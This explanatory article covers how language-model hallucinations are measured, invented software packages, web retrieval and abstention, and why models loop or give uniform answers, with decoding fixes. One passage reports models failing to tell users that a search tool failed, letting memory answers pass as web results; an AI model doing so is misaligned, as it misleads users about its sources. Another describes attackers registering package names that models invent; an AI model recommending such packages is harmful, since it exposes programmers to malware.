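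OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 with strong benchmark scores. But the next morning, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reported that developers who tried the model complained of more hallucinations. These were first impressions, and people who get a bad answer are more likely to post about it than people who get a good one.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

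When a model can decline to answer, there are two ways to calculate its hallucination rate. One divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. The other divides it by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer, which shows how often it guesses wrongly when it should have said it didn't know.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of a difficult question set called 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 27% when measured over all questions, but 68% when measured over only those it did not answer correctly.

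Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the second method for AA-Omniscience, a test covering 42 economically important fields. A model can have a high rate on this test without making many errors, as these two hypothetical models show.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
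| Cautious | 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 20% |
| Knowledgeable | 90 | 8 | 2 | 8% | 80% |

A more knowledgeable model can make fewer errors than another model and still have a hallucination rate four times as high on AA-Omniscience. The rate measures how cautious a model is, so it is only useful alongside the share of correct answers. Mythos Preview answered 70.8% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most 29.2% wrongly.

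### Invented software packages

Models that write code sometimes tell programmers to install packages (ready-made pieces of code) that do not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 40,000 programming questions each. He checked every package name against the live public registries for Python and JavaScript packages.

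The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. That gap has since disappeared, with DeepSeek's open model at 4.8%. The lowest rate among commercial models has barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026.

The ranking here also depends on whether the rate of invented packages is calculated per package mentioned or per question. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package but the lowest per question, at 2.2%, partly because it declined to answer or returned no usable code for 32% of the questions, and those replies couldn't contain an invented package. Among the questions it answered, the rate was about 3.1%, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which left only 1.3% unanswered.

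Checking for hallucinations is also error-prone. Earlier versions of the study used outdated package lists and sometimes misclassified correct code as an invented name. Fixing these problems lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to remain difficult even for models that can search the web. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions in the user's place, so each conversation has three replies. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

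An automatic judge then splits the replies into claims, finds the cited sources and reads them in full where possible. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, functions and settings, and a reply with even one counts as hallucinated. To limit the cost, the researchers judged 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, with up to five claims per reply, and all 200 programming conversations.

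| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
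| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

In these figures, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so Opus 4.5's 60% rate does not mean that 60% of its facts were wrong. A model without web search has to cite sources from memory. Half of the research questions were also based on papers with only 5 to 30 citations, which few people would ask a chatbot about. Models released since then may do better, as larger and newer models generally did within each company's range.

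The programming rates are much higher than Churilov's because HalluHard also checks whether functions and their settings exist. Its questions are also harder. One asks for five libraries in Scala, a less common programming language, that implement a specialised way of sharing data between computers.

Outside programming, hallucinations became more common as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply appeared again later. This fits the earlier explanation that models build on their own mistakes, but the share is small enough that direct copying probably explains only part of the increase. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they tend to require more detail. In programming, hallucinations became less common as conversations went on. Those conversations usually moved from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing a single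 function, which left the model less to make up.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching documents at answer time for the model to base its reply on. In 2021, a team led by Kurt Shuster at Facebook had chatbots look up passages in Wikipedia before replying, and human judges found that this substantially reduced invented facts. Most major chatbots can now search the web.

Search works very well for questions with short, easily found answers. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 Thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. About 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

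It works less well when the model has to explain what a source contains. The next table separates the two ways a claim can fail in HalluHard's research questions, though a claim can fail both ways at once.

| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
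| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With web search, the models rarely invented sources, but they often cited real ones for claims that those sources did not contain. For instance, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA uses questions whose answers should not change over time. A reader who only checks that the paper exists would miss this error.

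One cause is that models often have access to only part of a source. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models in the test could not open from a search result. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which may be why Claude's claims more often matched their sources. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarise, but it may be a poorer source for a specialist.

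Search did not help in every field. With search, Opus 4.5's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's in law from 33.5% to 35.6%, although both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

A search tool can also fail, and the model should then tell the user that it could not look anything up. Otherwise, the user might think that an answer from memory came from the web. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search and made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra did.

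### Reasoning and checking before replying

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes. In HalluHard's legal conversations, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning off and 28.8% with low reasoning. More reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's rate rose to 33.5% at the medium level and fell to 25.7% at the high level, while Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels.

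Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because models that reason more write longer, more detailed replies, and each added detail could be wrong. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at the low setting and 1,073 at the high setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

Another option is to have a second program check the draft before the user sees it. HalluHard's judge already does a similar check after the fact. HalluHard compared the judge with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively.

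At that level of accuracy, a checker would remove most unsupported claims but also some correct information. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and the checker misjudges 12% of each kind. It would remove about 26 of the unsupported claims and 8 of the 70 supported ones. Of the 66 claims left, 4 would be unsupported, or about 6% instead of 30%. The web searches for HalluHard's judge cost about one cent per reply, but running the model that reads the results costs extra, and the user would have to wait for the check to finish.

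### Abstention

A model that cannot find or verify an answer can say so, but the earlier experiment with repeated answers showed that doing so also means withholding some correct answers.

Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers that the researchers had made up, and others about real but little-known ones. Models were more likely to decline the questions about made-up works and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model has usually seen nothing about a made-up painting but may have seen a trace of an obscure one, enough to prompt a guess. A test that uses only made-up items could therefore overstate a model's honesty.

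Training can make abstention more or less common. GPT-5.2 Thinking abstained considerably more often than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure topics, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Song and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. The experiments on maths problems described earlier showed that rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can counteract this, but too large a reward would teach it to decline questions it could have answered.

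A model that declines more questions does not necessarily answer the rest more reliably. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini declined the most questions, but the packages it named were no more reliable than those the other models named.

### When people rely on wrong answers

Checking a chatbot's claims takes much longer than reading them. The two students who helped test HalluHard's judge needed about ten hours for ten replies, partly because they had to understand the research papers first. Few users would spend an hour checking one reply, especially when it is fluent and cites real sources.

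Even professionals sometimes fail to check a model's output. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the cases would have exposed the problem. Using a model with web search makes a lawyer less likely to cite a nonexistent case, but the lawyer may still cite a real one for something the court never said, an error that only someone who reads the decision would notice.

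Models sometimes invent names of software packages, which can expose programmers to attack. Anyone can register an unused package name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish harmful code under them. A programmer who follows the model's instructions then installs that code. Churilov found 104 names that all five models tested had invented, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' products.

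Attackers do not yet seem to be doing this on a large scale. Churilov accidentally made his list of invented names public for six months, and only about 1% of the names were registered in that time, the same rate as for names he had not published. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Someone registered another with malware after his tests.

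## Why do models repeat themselves?

A model builds on its own earlier text, which can trap it in repetition just as it can lead from one hallucination to another.

Chatbots repeat themselves in three ways. In a repetition loop, a model writes the same sentence again and again within one reply. A chatbot can also repeat something from earlier in the conversation, such as a question the user has already answered. And it can give thousands of people the same phrases and ideas, which none of them would notice from their own chats.

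### How a loop keeps going

Loops are most common when a program always picks highly probable tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if the same phrase occurred at least three times at the end. They also measured perplexity, or how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

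| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.86% |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.66% |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 1 | 22.7 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produce much more predictable text than people write. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so text made up only of likely words is bland. Sampling from all tokens at temperature 1 rarely causes loops, but it picks so many unlikely tokens that the text often stops making sense. For example, one continuation of a news story about stranded whales mentioned the migration of an animal called the "umidauda".

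Word-for-word repetition needs an explanation other than blandness. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability of each token. If "I love oranges" already appears in the text and the model reaches "I love" again, "oranges" is usually more probable than it was the first time. After one repeat, more than 90% of tokens were more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

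Repetition raised the probability of even random strings of words, but ordinary sentences reached higher probabilities after fewer copies. Greedy decoding therefore tends to produce the sentences most likely to start a loop.

Copying is usually useful. For example, a model writing about someone called Magruder has to reuse the name. Copying relies on attention, the process by which a model weights earlier tokens when predicting the next one. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that attention goes mainly to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once a loop fills the recent text with copies, the copies get more attention, which makes another copy more likely.

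Saving memory can make repetition worse. A chatbot stores its calculations for earlier tokens to avoid redoing them, and some systems save space by discarding those for tokens that receive little attention. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) points out that during a loop, these systems may keep the repeated text and discard the more varied text that could have helped the model leave the loop.

Suppose each copy of a sentence has a 99% chance of leading to another. The model then has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of leaving the loop within ten repeats, and it will write another 99 copies on average. If the chance were 50%, the model would leave within ten repeats 99.9% of the time. With greedy decoding, a loop can continue even without high probabilities. As long as every token in the sentence remains the likeliest choice, the model repeats the sentence until the reply reaches its length limit.

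### Data, decoding and training

One explanation is that models learn repetition from their training data. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that found a correlation between repetition in models' training data and repetition in their output. But Xu, Liu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of the sentences in their training data, a collection of Wikipedia articles, repeated the one before. That seems far too little repetition to explain loops in most of a model's greedy output.

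The overall share of repetitive text in the training data may matter less than what usually follows a repetition. If most passages that repeat a sentence five times repeat it a sixth time, as in a chorus or a spam page, a model can learn to continue the pattern even though such passages are rare. Pipis and colleagues tested this by training small models to find routes through a simple network. When one training example in 1,000 was an endless loop, the probability of going round again rose towards 100% as the loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

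The decoding method affects how often a model repeats itself. GPT-2 looped in over 70% of texts with greedy decoding and under 1% with some kinds of sampling. But every decoding method selects words using the model's probabilities, which favour repetition once it has started.

The third explanation is the training objective. Holtzman and colleagues argued that learning to predict one word at a time favours obvious text, so larger models trained the same way were unlikely to solve the problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues reduced loops by adding a training penalty for repeated sentences, which suggests that ordinary training does too little to discourage them. However, several later models fine-tuned to follow instructions rarely looped in Pipis and colleagues' tests, even though they had also learned by predicting tokens, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. The evidence best fits the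 view that training creates a tendency to repeat and decoding determines how often it appears.

### Repeated questions

A chatbot that asks the same question twice may have failed to use the user's answer rather than be stuck in a loop. Chirpy Cardinal asked redundant questions because the model had failed to use what the user said, not because it was copying earlier sentences.

A chatbot can also repeat a question because the conversation has hardly changed since it first asked. After an unclear answer, the most likely next reply may be the same question. Tests of recent models have focused on loops within a reply and similarity between replies, so it is unclear how often current assistants repeat questions this way.

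### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps. Pipis and colleagues tested nine openly available reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

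Every model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version. The small OpenThinker3 model looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4%. The researchers conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause, because a small model that had learned perfectly from its teacher would not have looped more often than the teacher did.

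They describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the model has difficulty identifying the next useful step but can easily restate earlier information. Suppose the teacher takes a useful step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single choice, so greedy decoding always picks it. In a route-finding task with these probabilities, a model using greedy decoding reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one of the five routes at random.

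In the second, the model keeps making the same mistake. OpenThinker3 had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made an error, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same error several more times. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a network where each training example took one of five routes at random. The model became slightly more likely to take some routes than others, and this bias persisted each time it returned to the start. With greedy decoding, it kept trying the same routes and reached the goal in 44% of attempts, compared with about 99% when decoding included some randomness.

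Raising the temperature reduces looping, but it doesn't make the model better at identifying the right step. At high temperatures, the small OpenThinker3 models mostly stopped looping, yet their responses were still much longer than their teacher model's.

Duan and colleagues wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, 100 for each of seven tasks, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits and working out who is lying in a logic puzzle. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements.

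| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

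Digit loops affected all kinds of models, probably because long calculations naturally contain repeated digits. Statement loops mainly affected open reasoning models. They tended to start when the model could not solve a problem but kept trying, with many sentences beginning with "But" or "Wait". In the sentences just before a loop, the model was already making the same points in different words.

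These rates are much higher than normal use would produce. On AIME 2025, no model Duan and colleagues tested looped on more than 10% of problems. Gemini and Claude ran with their default settings, so the comparison with the open models isn't exact.

The two studies disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they do within the same family, whereas Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship with size. Differences in training may partly explain the disagreement, because they can hide the effect of size when researchers compare models from different families. In the table, the larger of the two Qwen models trained on R1's output looped less, but QwQ-32B looped much less than either.

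### Gemini's looping bug

Users of Google's Gemini began reporting replies full of repeated self-criticism in June 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. During one failed coding task, Gemini wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and multiple universes. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, PC Gamer (2025) reported.

A Google product manager, Logan Kilpatrick, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". In August, Google said that it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already partly fixed it, according to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*. Less than 1% could still mean thousands of cases in every million conversations. Google didn't explain the cause in its statement. Gemini's output fits the pattern that Duan and colleagues describe, since it first repeated the same idea with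 small changes and then repeated the exact words.

Loops can also cost developers money, because companies charge them for each token a model produces. In *Gemini 2.5 Model Bug Causing Massive Bills* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer complained that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes filled its replies with the code for a line break until it reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

### The same answers for everyone

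If a teacher asks 30 students to write a metaphor about time, most of those who use a chatbot may submit "time is a river." Each of them would have seen only one good answer, with no sign that the others got the same one.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of sameness with 100 open-ended requests from real chats. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times, and a program represented the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers. Replies with the same meaning have similar lists and score close to 1. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same self-help page motto, which began "Empower Your Journey".

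Two replies can have a high similarity score without expressing the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined some of the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that replies expressing different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 because they answered the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of replies to the same request did so, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original comparison with replies to unrelated requests suggested.

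Counting ideas gives clearer evidence of sameness. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

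### The role of preference training

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) argues that preference training can make replies more alike because people tend to prefer familiar text. If raters slightly prefer "time is a river" to an equally good but less familiar metaphor, training will make the model use "time is a river" more often.

The training method can greatly amplify a small preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes this to the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version, whose strength is β. Suppose a share s of raters prefers reply A to reply B, and the scores used in training match their choices. If P₀ is the probability of a reply before preference training and P its probability afterwards, then in the ideal case

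$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the two replies start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer A, then at β = 1 the model produces A rather than B 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds of A over B are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model produces A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

However, preference training isn't always the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its later training. They measured how much the meaning varied among 16 replies to the same prompt, averaged over 15 tasks. In the version trained to reason, fine-tuning on example replies removed 62% of the original variety, and preference training removed another 4 percentage points. In the version trained to answer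 directly, fine-tuning removed 38% and preference training another 23 points. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, the reasoning version had 38% of the original variety left and the direct version had 34%.

Karouzos and colleagues link the larger loss of variety during fine-tuning to the reasoning version's examples, which came from only two models. But fine-tuning can also increase variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models start out less varied than the text they should match and others more varied, and fine-tuning can bring both closer to it.

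Some of the variety Olmo 3 lost was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues considered only correct answers to one set of programming problems, 38% of the decline in variety remained, so most of the decline came from the model making fewer mistakes. In creative writing, an automatic judge preferred the later versions' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, even though the later stories were much more alike.

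## What stops repetition?

Most remedies for repetition change how a program picks tokens without changing the model. Others retrain the model to make repetition less likely, or detect a loop and interrupt it.

### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Two common methods sample from only the most likely tokens, which is a compromise between greedy decoding and sampling from the whole vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

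Suppose a model completing "I'd like a cup of" gives "tea" a probability of 50%, "coffee" 25% and "cocoa" 15%, with the rest spread over other tokens. Top-k sampling with k = 3 keeps all three drinks, which raises "tea" to 56%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.7 keeps only "tea" and "coffee", which raises "tea" to 67%. If the model gave "tea" 95%, nucleus sampling would keep only "tea".

Sampling words with some randomness gives the model chances to leave a loop. But *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck et al., 2019) points out that sampling doesn't change the underlying model, which often still assigns high probability to repetitive phrasing.

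### Blocking and penalties

A blunter method bans repeated sequences. To block repeated four-token sequences, the program checks the last three tokens before choosing the next one. If the same three appeared earlier, it bans whatever token followed them. A chatbot using this method could write "the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds" only once.

The repetition penalty is softer. It lowers the score z of every token that has already appeared, using a setting θ that is usually between 1.1 and 1.3:

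$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z \cdot \theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

If a repeated token has a score of 5 and a new one has a score of 4, the repeated token has a probability of 73%. Dividing its score by 1.3 lowers the score to 3.85 and the probability to 46%. Negative scores must be multiplied instead, because dividing them would move them closer to zero and make the token more probable.

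This formula is flawed because its effect depends on where a model's scores lie relative to zero, which training does not determine. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing in an ordinary softmax, so 15 and 14 also give 73% and 27%. But dividing 15 by 1.3 gives 11.5, and the repeated token's probability falls to 8% instead of 46%. The same setting can therefore be mild for one model and severe for another. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that the share of already-used tokens with positive scores ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in a Qwen model for programming.

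The penalty also causes errors when the output needs repetition. JSON, a data-exchange format, uses the same braces, commas and quotation marks repeatedly. Hollows asked the Qwen model for JSON that followed 200 real-world templates. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. At θ = 1.1, the default in the popular program Ollama, 95.5% were valid, but at 1.3 only 23% were. Converting the scores to log-probabilities before applying the penalty brought valid outputs back to 97% but weakened the penalty. On six of seven models, no setting tested suppressed repetition as strongly as the original penalty did at 1.3.

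Two other penalties subtract from a token's score, so the size of the reduction doesn't depend on the score itself. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount if the token has appeared at all, and a frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance. Both still penalise necessary repetition, such as a person's name or a closing bracket, along with the unwanted kind.

### DRY

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already appeared. The program finds the longest stretch at the end of the text that matches an earlier stretch, and notes which token came next the first time. If the match is n tokens long and n is at least 2, the usual settings lower that token's score by

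$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-2}$$

Suppose a reply contains "Please contact our support team" and later reaches "Please contact our" again. If each word is one token, the match is three tokens long, and the repetition penalty lowers the score of "support" by 1.4 points. Its probability would fall from 73% to 40% if it originally scored 5 and the only alternative scored 4. If the model picks "support" anyway, the score of "team" drops by 2.45 points. After ten matching tokens, the penalty is 70 points, which makes copying another token practically impossible.

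To protect formatting, matches stop at "sequence breakers", which are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. DRY never penalises the breakers themselves.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Method | Tokens that continued an earlier sequence | MMLU | GSM8K |
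|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 6.5% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Blocking repeated sequences | 3.5% | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 79.1% | 92.0% |

Blocking prevented the most repetition but lowered maths scores by about 11 percentage points. In a separate test with a smaller model, human raters preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons and the repetition penalty's in 8%. They noted that the repetition penalty broke bulleted lists and led to wrong speaker names.

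An independent test of Weidmann's DRY was less favourable. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tried it on two smaller models and included harder maths problems. DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Mathematical working constantly reuses expressions, and DRY makes them harder to copy. In one case, a model correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2), then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

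DRY impaired quotation even more. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a given text word for word several times, the models succeeded more than 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% of the time with it. DRY also doesn't stop a model from repeating a point in new words.

### When a loop becomes inescapable

Chen and Wang mainly asked why a loop sometimes continues despite these methods. While a loop lasts, the text is completely predictable, so they could give models up to 200 copies of a passage and calculate the chance of another copy under any decoding method. To do this, they multiplied the probabilities of the passage's tokens.

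Nucleus sampling can make it impossible for a model to leave a repetition loop. Suppose the repeated sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 95%. With sampling from the whole vocabulary, the chance of ten more copies is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, each repeated token exceeds the cutoff on its own, so the program discards every alternative. If the probabilities stay that high, the sentence repeats until the reply reaches its length limit.

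Chen and Wang call this a lock. On eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, nucleus sampling at 0.9 left 71% to 100% of the test passages locked through the last ten copies, while sampling from the whole vocabulary left none locked.

Removing the cutoff helps less than this suggests, because a tiny chance of escaping a loop makes little difference when a reply has a length limit. At a temperature of 0.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B still looped until it reached the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 replies when sampling from the whole vocabulary, compared with 59 under the developer's recommended settings, which include a cutoff.

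A penalty with a fixed maximum can't guarantee an escape from a loop either. With p = 0.9, subtracting 1 from the repeated token's score raises the probability needed for a lock from 90% to about 96%, and subtracting 3 raises it to about 99.5%. After 200 copies, the typical token in a loop had a probability of about 99.8% or more. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of passages locked.

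A frequency penalty that counts the whole text grows with every copy, and it left no passage locked in repetition at the end of the test. But it also grows for useful words. When Chen and Wang asked Llama 3.1 for lists, tables and other structured text, even a mild penalty reduced the share of requested items that the model produced from 66% to 43%. Some programs count only the last 64 tokens by default, which also caps this penalty.

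DRY's penalty can grow very quickly, but its sequence breakers limit it in some loops. In a repeated JSON record, for example, there may be only a few tokens between one quotation mark or colon and the next. A match can't cross a breaker, so it stays short however many times the record repeats. If the longest run without a breaker is six tokens, the penalty never exceeds 4.3 points. With eight tokens, the maximum is 13.1.

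To test this, Chen and Wang inserted a colon into ordinary sentences at regular intervals. The table shows how many of the passages that locked into repetition under nucleus sampling alone stayed locked with DRY added.

| Tokens between colons | Still locked with DRY |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.2% |
| 12 or 24 | 0% |

With semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY removed every lock. The pattern also held when six models wrote freely. All 199 loops that appeared with DRY on had at most seven tokens between breakers.

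The researchers' solution is a second penalty based on how many times the same 24 tokens have led to the same next token. It ignores breakers, starts at the second such recurrence and triples with each further one. Under DRY alone, 150 of 1,800 structured replies from five models looped until they reached the length limit. Adding the new penalty reduced this to zero, and replacing DRY's penalty with it left one. The replacement also restored normal accuracy in maths and about half of the lost ability to copy text on request. The new penalty still acts only after the model has begun to repeat itself, so the underlying tendency remains.

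### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues tried to remove that tendency. Unlikelihood training adds a second part to the ordinary training loss, for a set C of unwanted tokens:

$$L = -\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

Here xₜ is the correct token, and α sets the strength of the second part. An unwanted token with a probability of 90% adds 2.3 to the loss (using natural logarithms and α = 1). At 10% it adds only 0.1, so training pushes its probability down.

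In the first version of the method, the unwanted tokens are all tokens that appeared earlier in the text, except the correct next token. In the second, the model writes a continuation, and every token in a repeated sequence counts as unwanted. This trains the model on the kind of loops it produces, which are rare in human text.

Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and measured how many four-word sequences in its greedy output were repeats. Repeats made up 44.2% of the sequences after ordinary training and 5.8% after both kinds of unlikelihood training, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. The second kind took just 1,500 training steps and also worked on GPT-2, where repetition fell from 50.6% to 4.2%.

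When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the new model's text 82% of the time. They preferred it to text the ordinary model produced with nucleus sampling 59% of the time, which could have been chance. A small group of language researchers made the same choice 83% of the time.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the method to dialogue. In long answers to everyday questions, it cut the share of repeated sequences within a reply from 61.7% to 5.5%. But reducing one kind of repetition could increase another. In conversations based on Wikipedia, training against copying from the source text and earlier turns reduced such copying from 44.1% to 22.9% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%.

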